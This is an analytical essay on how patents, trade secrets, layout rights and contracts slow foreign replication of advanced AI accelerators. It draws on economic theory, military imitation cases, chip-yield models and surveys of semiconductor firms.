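# How far intellectual property protections slow foreign replication of advanced AI chips

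## AI chips, the rights that protect them, and what counts as replication

AI accelerators are processors built to train or run artificial intelligence models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw video games but suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job. A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control the designs of the most advanced chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories.

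These companies hold patents, trade secrets and copyrights, and bind their partners by contract. Intellectual property law lets them sue imitators, but it applies country by country, and a government that wants its own advanced chips can decline to enforce foreigners' rights within its borders. China is the main current example, and the Soviet bloc copied Western chips during the Cold War. How long the law can delay such a state depends on which parts of chip-making the law covers and what the state is trying to make.

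### One accelerator, from design to use

Nvidia designs the B300, an accelerator in its Blackwell generation, but owns no chip factory. In *Broadcom and Marvell land major AI accelerator orders, TSMC remains key manufacturer*, Chuang and Kuo put Nvidia's share of the GPU market above 90% and expected it to come under pressure after 2026 from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report*, 31,000 of the company's roughly 42,000 employees work in research and development, and more than half of its engineers work on software. The hardware designers start from an architecture, a plan of which units do the arithmetic and how data moves between them.

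Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn that plan into a drawing of billions of transistors. Every advanced chip depends on tools from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the three companies' combined market share at over 85%. The market researcher TrendForce put their 2024 shares at 31%, 30% and 13% respectively, or 74% in total. The primer counts the engineering-software firm Ansys as part of Synopsys, which may explain some of the gap.

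Chip designers license some of their circuits as finished blocks, such as processor cores or the interfaces that carry data on and off the chip. The industry confusingly calls these blocks "IP". According to Global Market Insights' *Global Semiconductor IP Market Size* (2026), Arm, the British designer of processor cores, had over 40% of this market in 2025, but much of its business is in phones. In high-performance computing, the industry site SemiWiki attributed the growth in 2024 to interface blocks from Synopsys, Cadence, Alphawave and Rambus.

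The finished design goes to a foundry, which prints it layer by layer onto discs of silicon called wafers and cuts the wafers into individual chips, or dies. TSMC of Taiwan holds over 60% of the foundry market and nearly 90% of the market for the most advanced chips, according to the International Business Times (2026). The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia's Blackwell chips use TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, which are variants of its 5-nanometre node, while AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use the denser 3-nanometre node.

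A chip's arithmetic units sit idle unless memory supplies data quickly enough. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of DRAM placed right beside the logic die. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers. SK Hynix has long led the HBM market, and Samsung and Micron are the other two main suppliers. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 of the earlier H200. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory grew from about half of the component cost of leading American accelerators at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

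Joining logic to memory is a separate manufacturing problem. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Contractors such as Hon Hai then assemble and test the product. Customers program it through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Over 7.5 million developers use CUDA or the company's other tools.

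### What each right covers

Most countries, including China and Russia, belong to the World Trade Organization. Members must meet the minimum standards in the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), usually known as TRIPS, and must treat foreigners no worse than their own nationals. The rights are still national, so an American company with a complaint about a factory in Shanghai generally needs a right under Chinese law and has to bring its case in a Chinese court.

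A patent covers a product or process that is new, inventive and capable of industrial use. For at least twenty years from the filing date, the owner can stop others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, and a patent on a process also covers goods made directly by it. In exchange, the applicant must disclose the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. An engineer who makes or uses the invention infringes the patent even if they developed it independently. The patent does not restrict anything outside its claims, or any use after it expires or in a country where the owner never obtained one. Nvidia's American patents therefore cannot block a Chinese accelerator that never leaves China, whatever lawsuits or import bans owners pursue elsewhere. Governments can also license a patent without the owner's consent, although for semiconductors TRIPS allows this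 only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive conduct.

Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is not generally known in its field, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, this can include a secret combination of publicly known steps, or a record of failed experiments, which would save a rival from repeating them. Protection requires no registration and lasts until the secret gets out. The holder has no exclusive right to the information and can sue only those who obtain, use or disclose it dishonestly, including a company that buys it knowing that the seller broke a promise of confidence. Many countries also provide for criminal penalties. It is generally lawful to discover the same information independently or to reverse engineer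 a product, which means taking apart one on the market to learn how it works. Employees who leave may take their general skill and experience with them.

WIPO's advice on choosing between patents and secrecy partly explains how foundries behave. Buyers can examine a product, so its visible features make poor secrets, whereas a manufacturing process can stay inside the plant. TSMC calls patents and trade secrets "dual tracks" in its *2024 Annual Report*, but ip fray's *TSMC patent filing strategy* notes that the company has historically preferred not to rely too heavily on its patents. The raw counts are consistent with this. TSMC (2026) reported 670,000 entries in its internal trade secret register since 2013, against just over 56,000 patents in its *2022 Annual Report*. I would not make much of the ratio, because an entry is not equivalent to a patent. It is a record in a company database,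 and no court has tested whether it meets the legal definition of a trade secret.

Copyright protects the code of computer programs, including Nvidia's software and chip design tools, as literary works. It covers only the wording of the code, not ideas, procedures or methods of operation, so a rival may write new code that does the same thing. Where the term does not depend on an author's lifetime, protection lasts at least 50 years from authorised publication.

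Chip layouts have their own intellectual property right, which lasts at least ten years under TRIPS. The American statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, calls the layout a mask work and ends protection if the owner does not apply for registration within two years of first selling the chip. It lets anyone reproduce a layout to analyse it, and then use the results in an original layout for sale. The law firm blog Filewrapper's *Integrated Circuit Layout Design Protection Series* (2023) adds that the right is narrower than a patent or copyright and gives the owner no control over modified versions. The right is also limited in practice because engineers draw a layout for one foundry's process, and another foundry could not print it without extensive redrawing.

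Contracts fill some of the gaps. A licence can restrict how a customer uses software, and in some countries a purchase agreement can forbid the reverse engineering that trade secret law would allow. These terms bind only the parties to the contract and last as long as those parties agree, subject to national law. TRIPS allows governments to act against abusive terms, such as a ban on challenging a patent's validity.

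Companies usually combine these rights, so the table shows only where each matters most.

| Stage | Leading company | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and chip design | Nvidia | Patents, trade secrets, layout right |
| Design software | Synopsys, closely followed by Cadence | Copyright, licence terms |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Arm | Patents, copyright, licence terms |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Trade secrets, patents |
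| HBM | SK Hynix | Trade secrets, patents |
| Packaging | TSMC | Trade secrets, patents |
| Software for users | Nvidia | Copyright, licence terms |

### Three targets of replication

The narrowest form of replication is copying a specific chip. Someone can strip the chip layer by layer, photograph the circuits and redraw them, or steal the design files. Patents and the layout right both restrict selling the copy. For a current accelerator such as the B300, these rights may be a smaller obstacle than manufacturing, because even a perfect drawing is of little use to a factory that cannot print circuits that fine.

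A state can instead try to match the chip's performance with a design of its own. It may accept a larger or hotter chip, or link more chips together to make up for weaker ones. Independent design avoids claims based on copyright, the layout right and trade secrets, which leaves patents as the main legal risk. Nvidia already names Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu among its competitors.

Matching the leader's volume and cost is much harder and depends heavily on yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies. A foundry with an 80% yield gets 48 working chips from it, and one with a 30% yield gets 18, so the second foundry spends about 2.7 times as much on wafers per working chip. The follower also needs memory and packaging on the same scale as the leader. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up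 from $22 billion the year before.

A military programme that needs a few thousand processors might accept a chip that matches the original's performance at any price, but a national AI industry would also care about cost.

### How to measure a delay

The usual measure is years behind, the time between the leader reaching a given level and the follower reaching it. The result depends on the milestone chosen, because a laboratory sample, a first product on sale and mass production can be years apart. Comparing the follower's sample with the leader's mass production makes the gap look smaller than it is.

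Yield is a better measure of manufacturing mastery, but foundries rarely publish it, and outsiders' estimates must account for chip size because larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Output is easier to estimate from shipments and components, but it can overstate a country's manufacturing ability because accelerators can be built from imported parts. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American export controls closed off that trade. Chinese accelerators that used those stacks count as output but don't show that China could make the memory.

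The delay due to intellectual property rights is the actual lag minus the lag that would have occurred without them. Nobody observes the lag without the rights, so even an accurate measurement of the actual lag doesn't show how much of it the rights caused. If a follower arrives four years late, and technical difficulty and export controls would have held it back three and a half years anyway, the rights account for the other six months.

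The causes also overlap in time and place. In late May 2025 the three big design-software companies reportedly received orders to stop selling to China without a licence, and access later resumed. During the halt, copyright, licence terms and export controls all restricted Chinese designers' use of the same software. Nvidia's sales in China have also faced several restrictions at once. The United States has restricted exports of its A100 and H100 chips since August 2022, and later rules covered the weaker models it made for Chinese buyers. The Chinese government has also discouraged customers from buying Nvidia's data centre products. By the end of its 2026 fiscal year Nvidia considered itself effectively shut out of that market, and argued that its absence had helped competitors build larger developer and customer ecosystems. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but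 if it is right, the controls made its chips harder to get while weakening the advantage its own ecosystem gave it over competitors.

WIPO points out that a company using a stolen secret will most likely hide the fact, so court cases include only the thefts that somebody detected and could prove.

### The rival answers

If patents cause the delay, a state that ignores them should catch up quickly at home and face problems mainly when it exports. Published patents would help it, since they describe the inventions.

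If trade secrets slow replication, the pattern should be different, with sudden advances after leaks and thefts. It matters whether the law or the secrecy itself causes the delay, because locked doors and restricted files protect a recipe even in a country whose courts would never punish its theft.

A follower with every document might still fail, however, if the important part is tacit knowledge, the know-how of experienced people and teams that documents do not fully convey. In that case, hiring engineers should help far more than stealing files. Trade secret law covers only part of this know-how, since it restrains an engineer from passing on a former employer's recipe but not from using general skill.

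Software lock-in affects whether customers will adopt a rival chip more than whether a factory can make one. A rival accelerator could match Nvidia's hardware and still sell poorly because buyers have built their programs, tools and skills around CUDA. A government that can tell its companies what to buy can get around this, but those companies would have to rewrite their software.

Export controls restrict goods and services as well as know-how. If they are the main cause of delays in replication, those delays should concentrate at the stages that need foreign machines, memory or foundry work, and should change when the rules do. The controls may also give the target a reason to build its own supply. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch and Junusova describe Chinese efforts to replace or design around American design software and circuit blocks as controls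 expand. Their study received funding from the chip equipment and design-software industries. They see a slow decline in the American share of the market, but they rank workforce shortages and weak enforcement of the controls as more pressing threats to American economic security.

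## What theory predicts about copying a chip

Intellectual property law can slow a copier by making the copy unprofitable or by preventing the copier from getting something it needs. Economists have mostly studied the first effect. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* models an offender who weighs the gain from an offence against the expected punishment, which is roughly the size of the punishment times the chance of receiving it. A company considering copying a foreign chip can make the same comparison. Its expected loss is the chance that a court finds it liable times the amount the court can collect, which depends on how much of the company's sales and assets the court can reach.

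### Courts that cannot collect

In a hypothetical example, a company would earn $5 billion by copying a chip. It has a 50% chance of losing a lawsuit abroad, but the court can reach only 10% of the profit, or $0.5 billion. The expected loss is therefore $0.25 billion, which leaves an expected profit of $4.75 billion. Even if the company were certain to lose the case, it would give up only $0.5 billion. If the court could reach all the profit, the same 50% chance of losing would mean an expected loss of $2.5 billion.

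Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies accidents in which the people at fault own less than the harm they cause. They have too little reason to be careful, because they won't have to pay for all of that harm. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes this limit on payment from the chance that a defendant escapes suit altogether, which reduces expected liability proportionally. The difference matters for chips because larger awards can make up for a low chance of liability, but they can't make a defendant pay more than it has. In the invented case, tripling the award to $15 billion would still yield only $0.5 billion.

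A government that wants the chip can change every number in this calculation. It can repay the company's losses, so a foreign judgment becomes one more cost of the programme. It can go ahead with a project that loses money for the sake of benefits outside the company's accounts, such as a secure supply for its military. It can use its own courts to bring the chance of liability at home close to zero, although foreign courts can still rule. If it steers domestic buyers to the copy, or gives the work to a company with no business abroad, a foreign court will have little to collect. But a company kept at home gives up export revenue and perhaps foreign partners. Deterrence should therefore work best on companies that already sell a lot abroad, and hardly at all on a subsidised supplier to the home market.

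Damages also arrive late. A company that starts production in 2027 and pays damages in 2031 has had four years of chips, and its engineers keep what they learned. An injunction, a court order to stop an activity, can cause a real delay if it comes before the copier has what it needs. A foreign injunction has no force in the copier's own country unless the courts there choose to enforce it, so it has to stop something abroad, such as a foundry that was going to make the chip or a supplier about to ship a machine. Once a domestic factory is running, the same order would do little beyond blocking exports.

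### Teece on who profits from an invention

The deterrence model assumes that the company can copy the chip. The economist David Teece examined what copying takes in a 1986 article on why inventors so often lose out to the companies that follow them. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that article, describes the case of the CAT scanner. The British company EMI invented the scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features, and General Electric was taking orders for its own by 1976. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and soon left the business, even though courts later upheld some of its patent claims. The machine was so complicated that hospitals needed training and servicing, which General Electric could provide and EMI could not.

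Teece's explanation starts with how well the law protects an invention and how hard the technology is to imitate. Patents work fairly well for new chemicals and simple mechanical inventions, but rivals can invent around many other patents at modest cost. Teece considers patents especially weak for manufacturing processes, a claim that surveys of chip companies can test. Tacit knowledge is harder for spies to steal than written knowledge, because someone who has it usually has to demonstrate it in person. Where protection is strong, it mainly gives the inventor time to fix a poor first design or build up the rest of the business.

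Teece calls the rest of the business complementary assets, meaning the factories, distribution, servicing and software that turn an invention into a product people buy. Some are generic, like a plant that makes running shoes, and anyone can buy or rent them. Others are specialised to the product and slow to build. When an invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the specialised assets.

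For an AI accelerator, this predicts that the design will be easier to copy than the manufacturing. The design exists as computer files, which a thief can take, but manufacturing depends on specialised plant and on staff who know how to run it. A state that cancelled every foreign patent tomorrow should gain little until it also had a foundry, a source of HBM, a packaging line and usable software. Replication does not have to be profitable, though, and a state may accept a chip on which its maker loses money. EMI's fate also shows that a capable rival can offer a competing product within about three years.

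Teece also describes a form of protection that does not depend on courts. Petrochemical companies license processes that use proprietary catalysts, and a licensee cannot work out how to make the catalyst by analysing it. A licensee who breaks the contract may lose the supply and have to close the plant. Chip factories similarly depend on foreign machines and on the parts and servicing those machines need. Suppliers have this leverage because they are the only source, so it works even in a country that ignores intellectual property, and governments can use it through export controls.

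Teece's own forecast for chips has proved less accurate. After Intel had lost its technical lead, he warned that the United States could not prosper by designing chips while companies in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan made them, because the profits would go to the cheapest manufacturer. Yet Nvidia dominates the GPU market without owning a factory. The framework can explain this, because CUDA is a specialised complementary asset that Nvidia owns. But Teece did not foresee which asset would matter, and if the decisive asset can be identified only afterwards, the framework is better at explaining outcomes than predicting them.

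### Whether complexity has made imitation harder

Political scientists have debated a similar problem with weapons. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in the *International Security* article *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, dispute the common assumption that rising powers can copy the leader's weapons quickly and cheaply. They argue that imitation is worthwhile only if the imitator can acquire the necessary laboratories, factories and skills without great difficulty (which they call absorptive capacity) and if the leader's know-how spreads easily. In their view, both conditions held before the First World War, but growing complexity has since undermined them.

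A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with others, so engineers spend years testing and correcting, and much of what they learn is never written down. That knowledge is also spread across a large organisation. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could pass on only a fraction of it.

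Gilli and Gilli support the argument with two cases. Britain commissioned the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany, with little more than a decade of experience in building warships, had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate, with 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hitting their targets. China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter took much longer, although China had far more help. Chinese hackers stole about 50 terabytes of data, including stealth fighter designs, and China obtained the wreck of an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began, with older and weaker engines than its designers had planned.

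The savings were modest too, given that Gilli and Gilli consider the J-20 inferior to the F-22. They cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14% to 20%, but these figures imply 16% to 30%.

Two other cases in the article are closer to chip manufacturing. The Soviet Union learned through a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million, even with lawful access to all the surviving records. Patent and trade secret claims did not block either effort.

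In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley accepted Gilli and Gilli's argument for systems as demanding as stealth aircraft but doubted that it extends much further, since many countries have mastered cruise and ballistic missiles. He considered the *Dreadnought* a poor match for stealth because it mostly rearranged existing technology, and suggested that precision-guided munitions, where China has done better, might be a fairer modern comparison. Farley also pointed out that Gilli and Gilli leave out legal barriers. He thought intellectual property law probably holds back countries such as China by limiting their access to parts of the industrial base they would need, but he offered no evidence for this.

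Later events partly support each side. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that the first photographs of two new Chinese "sixth-generation" fighters appeared in late December 2024, and thought that observers generally underestimate the pace of China's military modernisation. 19FortyFive's *China's 6th-Gen Fighters Have a Problem* describes a growing range of Chinese engines that still lag well behind American ones in reliability and time between overhauls. China has produced new airframes faster than good engines. If chips follow the same pattern, competitive designs should appear well before the factories that can make them cheaply.

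### What a latecomer saves

Gilli and Gilli argue against a view that goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote of the "advantage of backwardness". On this view, a follower knows that a technology can be built, and roughly how. It can skip the leader's dead ends, buy machines that the leader's suppliers took decades to perfect, and hire people who have already done the job. It can then spend the money it saves on early research on improving the product. Japan's navy, for example, still relied mostly on British-built ships in 1905, but by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. An article on the website China-US Focus applies the argument to China's military today but treats backwardness as an opportunity that a country can waste.

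The obvious way to acquire tacit knowledge is to hire people who have it. Trade secret law leaves departing staff free to use their general skill, as Abiri (2025) points out about AI researchers in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. One engineer can't bring the knowledge of a whole process, as Gilli and Gilli say of aircraft, but a company that recruits dozens of people from the right departments gets much more of it, and may even get a team that is used to working together.

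Chips also differ from fighters in ways that favour the follower. Combat aircraft need skills and machine tools that civilian industry has little use for, whereas a country that already makes phone processors and ordinary memory has much of what it needs to attempt an accelerator. A chip factory prints the same pattern thousands of times and can measure the result after each change, so its engineers get feedback far sooner than the builders of a new aircraft. A follower can also buy some of the skill in the form of equipment. KLA, for example, makes machines that locate defects on wafers, often less than 10 nanometres across, that a factory would otherwise have to guess at. Foreign equipment makers would sell to most followers if their own governments allowed it.

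Even a large saving may not close the gap, because the leader keeps advancing. Suppose the leader introduces a new process node every two years, and the follower starts four nodes behind but needs only a year and a half for each. The follower reaches the leader's present node in six years. It needs 24 years to catch up with the leader, because it gains only one node every six years. A government that wants a chip as good as today's best is therefore in a much better position than one that wants to compete with the leader for sales.

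If Gilli and Gilli are right, a follower should spend nearly as much time and money on each node as the leader did, and stolen documents should make little difference. Under the latecomer argument, early progress should be quick and cheap, with sudden jumps after a company recruits a team or installs new equipment, and delays when it loses access to either. Under both theories, patents matter little inside the follower's own borders. Trade secret law can restrict what recruits pass on, so it could matter more under the latecomer argument.

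### Process knowledge in numbers

A factory can have the right drawings and machines and still fail because defects ruin too many of its chips. In the most basic model, fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, and a chip works only if none lands on it. The yield, or share of chips that work, is then exp(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Large AI chips are close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, which *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chip designers, gives as 33 by 26 millimetres, or about 8.6 square centimetres.

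For a chip of 8 square centimetres and a density of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the expected number of defects per chip is 0.8 and the yield is 45%. At a density of 0.5, the expected number rises to 4 and the yield drops to 1.8%. On a wafer with room for 60 such chips, a factory with the lower density gets 27 working chips and a factory with the higher density gets one. A fivefold difference in defect density therefore leads to about a 25-fold difference in the number of wafers needed per working chip. The lower density is realistic for a mature process. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) uses 0.09 for TSMC's 7-nanometre node and estimates a yield of around 60% for a die of 5.1 square centimetres.

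*Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* explains that the basic model underestimates the yields of large chips because real defects tend to cluster. Several may land on one chip and none on its neighbours. Engineers often use the formula (1 + A × D / α)^(−α) instead, where a smaller α means more clustering. If α is 2, for illustration, the two yields become 51% and 11%. The weaker factory then needs about five times as many wafers per working chip, which a determined government could pay for much more easily than 25 times as many.

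A follower could also avoid large chips. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a die of one square centimetre has a yield of 61% in the basic model, so a designer could divide the 8-square-centimetre chip into eight dies, test each one and join the good ones. Some would then be lost in the joining. *Wafer-scale Computing* describes research in which each electrical connection succeeded more than 99.99% of the time, but a die with over 2,000 connections bonded correctly only 81% of the time. If all eight dies had to bond at that rate, with no repairs, only 19% of the assemblies would work. Improvements raised the success rate to 99.998% per die, but a follower would have to develop such improvements itself or find someone who already has.

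The same losses can also be estimated from the number of manufacturing steps. According to KLA, every chip requires more than a thousand. If each of a thousand steps succeeds 99.9% of the time, 37% of the chips survive them all, and at 99.99% the figure is 90%. *Process Integration*, a set of course notes from Kiel University, points out that many steps are measurements and checks that barely affect the yield, so the number of steps that matter is smaller than the total. Leading chipmakers also have to raise their yields over time. According to WikiChip, yields can be below 40% while a company is bringing up a new process, which is a reason not to give too much weight to early estimates of Chinese yields.

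The step model also suggests that a leading chipmaker loses far more when a secret reaches a close competitor than when the same secret reaches a country building its first advanced factory. A copier that performs 990 of the thousand steps perfectly but succeeds only 90% of the time at each of the other ten has a yield of 35%. A few pages of notes, or one engineer who knows what is wrong with those ten steps, could nearly triple its output. A beginner with the same help who manages only 99% on each of the other 990 steps would still have a yield of about 0.005%, or one working chip in 20,000.

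## What chip companies say protects them

Teece claimed that patents do little to protect manufacturing processes, and research managers can judge that from experience. Economists asked American managers about it in 1983 and 1994, and the US government now asks companies a simpler version of the question. Chip companies did not rate patents as their best protection in any of these surveys. But they kept filing for patents in growing numbers, so either the ratings are misleading or patents serve a purpose that the surveys didn't cover.

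### Two surveys of research managers

*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reported the results of the first survey, usually called the Yale survey, of 650 research executives in 130 lines of business. All worked for publicly traded companies, so the survey largely missed small start-ups. Each executive rated how well various forms of protection worked in their industry as a whole, from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective").

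The semiconductor executives rated patents 3.2 on average for preventing copying of new processes and 4.5 for new products. The averages for all industries were 3.5 and 4.3, so chips were fairly ordinary. Drug companies rated patents 4.9 and 6.5. Levin and colleagues think the difference comes from how easily an owner can prove infringement. Comparing two molecules shows whether they are identical, but a chip has many parts, and a court may have to decide whether a rival's component does much the same job in much the same way. Across all industries, executives thought the main weakness of patents was that competitors could lawfully invent around them.

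Levin and colleagues give only all-industry averages for the other forms of protection. For new processes, executives rated lead time (the advantage of being first) 5.1, cutting costs quickly through experience 5.0, and secrecy 4.3. For new products, they rated sales and service highest, at 5.6, and secrecy lowest, at 3.6.

A scale like this has no fixed meaning, since one executive's 4 may be another's 5. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, tried to get round the problem in the Carnegie Mellon survey of 1994. They obtained answers from 1,478 industrial laboratories, about 54% of the eligible ones they approached. They asked each manager what share of the laboratory's innovations over the past three years each form of protection had effectively protected. Managers chose one of five bands, such as 10% to 40%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints.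 The semiconductor managers gave these answers:

| Form of protection | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 60.0% | 57.5% |
| Lead time | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| Own manufacturing plant and know-how | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| Sales and service | 42.2% | 32.2% |
| Patents | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Other legal rights | 22.5% | 8.3% |

Only 18 semiconductor managers answered the survey, so the averages are less precise than their decimals make them look. If one manager had switched from the lowest band to the highest, the average would have moved by five points. The gap between secrecy and patents is too wide to be explained by one or two odd answers, but the order of secrecy and lead time could easily be due to chance.

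The percentages also give every innovation equal weight, regardless of its value. Cohen and colleagues point out that a company might protect only a tenth of its innovations with patents and still earn most of its money from that tenth.

In the 33 industries that Cohen and colleagues could compare, secrecy never ranked first or second for protecting products in the 1983 Yale survey, but it did in 24 of them in 1994. They could not explain the change, though managers had become more worried about what patents reveal, and 24% gave disclosure as the main reason for not patenting their most recent unpatented invention. Yet managers at Japanese companies, asked the same questions at about the same time, rated secrecy the least effective of the major protections and patents among the most effective. The ratings evidently depend a good deal on where a company does business, so American ratings may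 not apply to China.

### The official survey

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, runs a much broader survey with the Census Bureau. It covers companies with at least ten American employees that do or fund research, and asks whether each type of right is very important, somewhat important or not important to them. According to NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*, 48.9% of makers of semiconductors and other electronic components called trade secrets very important in 2022. For utility patents, which cover inventions, 31.1% called them very important and 46.7% called them not important. NCSES does not separate products from processes.

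Mask work protection, which covers chip layouts, was very important to 24.4% of chip and component makers, compared with 4.9% of companies in all industries. But more than half of the chip and component makers considered it unimportant.

Two years earlier, NCSES had reported 59.2% for trade secrets, 33.3% for utility patents and 28.3% for mask works. Secrecy is unlikely to have lost so much of its value between 2020 and 2022, so a ten-point difference may be mostly noise. The gap between trade secrets and patents is larger than ten points in both years.

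These figures count every company equally, so small companies influence them far more than their share of chip production would justify. Among companies in all industries with 10 to 19 American employees, 27.3% called utility patents very important and 48.5% called trade secrets very important. Among those with 25,000 or more, the figures were 58.3% and 66.7%. NCSES does not report large chip companies separately, but if they resemble large companies in general, they value patents much more than the chip industry average suggests.

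Among makers of chip-manufacturing machinery, 60% called each of the two rights very important. Most of this group's percentages are multiples of 20, which suggests that they come from very few companies. A machine maker does have more reason than a foundry to want patents, since customers can take its product apart.

### Why chip companies patent anyway

American chip companies obtained about 0.3 patents per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in 1982 and about 0.6 in 1992. The rate hardly rose for manufacturers as a whole. *The patent paradox revisited* (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001) tries to explain why the chip industry was obtaining patents so quickly even though it placed little value on them.

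Researchers interviewed managers at four chip manufacturers and three design companies in 1998. One manufacturer had owned 30 patents in 1990 and later filed more than 300 applications in a single year. Another raised its filings from around 100 in 1993 to more than 650 in 1996, while its research budget hardly changed. Its filings rose because it had begun to patent inventions that it would previously have left unpatented.

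The managers said that American courts had become tougher on patent infringement. In 1982 the United States created a single appeals court for patent cases, which turned out to favour patent owners. In 1986 Kodak had to leave the instant camera business after losing a patent suit to Polaroid, which years later won almost $1 billion in damages. In 1985 and 1986 Texas Instruments enforced its chip patents in court, then charged other chipmakers higher royalties. Manufacturers had assumed that the worst penalty for infringement was paying royalties late, but now a judge might shut down their factory. They also had more to lose, since the cost of a new plant had risen from about $100 million in the early 1980s to over $1 billion by the mid-1990s, and a plant's useful life had halved.

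No manufacturer could be sure of avoiding everyone else's patents, because a single chip may use hundreds or thousands of patentable technologies. The best defence was to own patents that the other side was probably infringing too. Companies in this position usually license their patents to each other, and the one with the weaker collection pays the difference. A manager in the electronics industry told Cohen and colleagues that a company with 10 good patents facing one with 15 would owe for the other five. Some people Hall and Ziedonis interviewed said negotiators counted patents because working out their value was too difficult.

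A new manufacturer with no patents to trade has to pay for licences. Hall and Ziedonis quote an industry executive's estimate that it would need $100 million to $200 million for licences to basic manufacturing principles, which "do not transfer any currently useful technologies". If that is right, the licences protected buyers from lawsuits but didn't help them make chips, so a state that refused to pay would have missed out on very little technical knowledge.

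Hall and Ziedonis then tested the managers' account on 95 American chip companies and the 17,228 patents they successfully applied for between 1979 and 1995. Their statistical model predicts how many patents a company will obtain each year from its size, its research spending and its plant and equipment per employee. With those factors held constant, patenting grew by about 10% a year after 1986 and had roughly doubled by 1995. The timing fits the Polaroid and Texas Instruments cases better than the creation of the court in 1982.

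They also compared 34 established companies over time. In 1979–1983, companies with more plant per employee did not patent noticeably more than others. By 1989–1993, companies with 10% more plant per employee had almost 6% more patents, while the link between research spending and patenting had nearly vanished. One would expect this pattern if companies were patenting to protect their factories from lawsuits, but it is harder to explain if they were patenting mainly to protect the results of their research.

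The study can't prove that the courts caused the change, since other things happened to the industry in the same years. It also leaves out IBM, Motorola and the large Asian chipmakers because their research budgets covered too many other products, even though these companies owned many of the most important patents.

Design companies, which had no factories to lose, used patents differently from manufacturers. They wanted to keep competitors out of specialised markets and to have something to show investors. Design companies founded after 1982 obtained almost five times as many patents as otherwise similar companies. Nvidia also designs chips without owning a factory, so patents may be worth more to it than the industry's average rating implies, although it is now far larger than any design company in the sample.

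This kind of bargaining works only if each side can hurt the other. A chipmaker with its factories and customers in China has little to fear from an American injunction, so it has little reason to negotiate. It has more to fear once it exports, but by then it may have patents of its own. Levin and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the American industry in the 1980s, when established companies rarely licensed a newcomer until it had a significant share of the market, and prudent newcomers built up patents in the meantime to force a deal.

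### TSMC's register of secrets

TSMC has gone further than most companies in recording what it keeps secret. It began building an internal register in 2013, and employees had made 475,462 entries by the end of 2024, according to its annual report. The register has since grown to the 670,000 entries mentioned earlier.

Employees added about 40,000 entries a year on average to TSMC's trade secret register through 2024, and then almost 195,000 more by 2026. It seems unlikely that TSMC started discovering valuable secrets several times as fast. The company has introduced an "Intelligent Reminder System" for registrations and uses generative AI to analyse the entries, so the total probably depends partly on how hard managers encourage people to file. TSMC gives annual awards for the best entries, and only about one in 145 had won by the end of 2024. TSMC says a separate category for ideas that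 save energy or cut emissions had 1,872 entries by then, many of which would presumably do little to help someone copy a process node.

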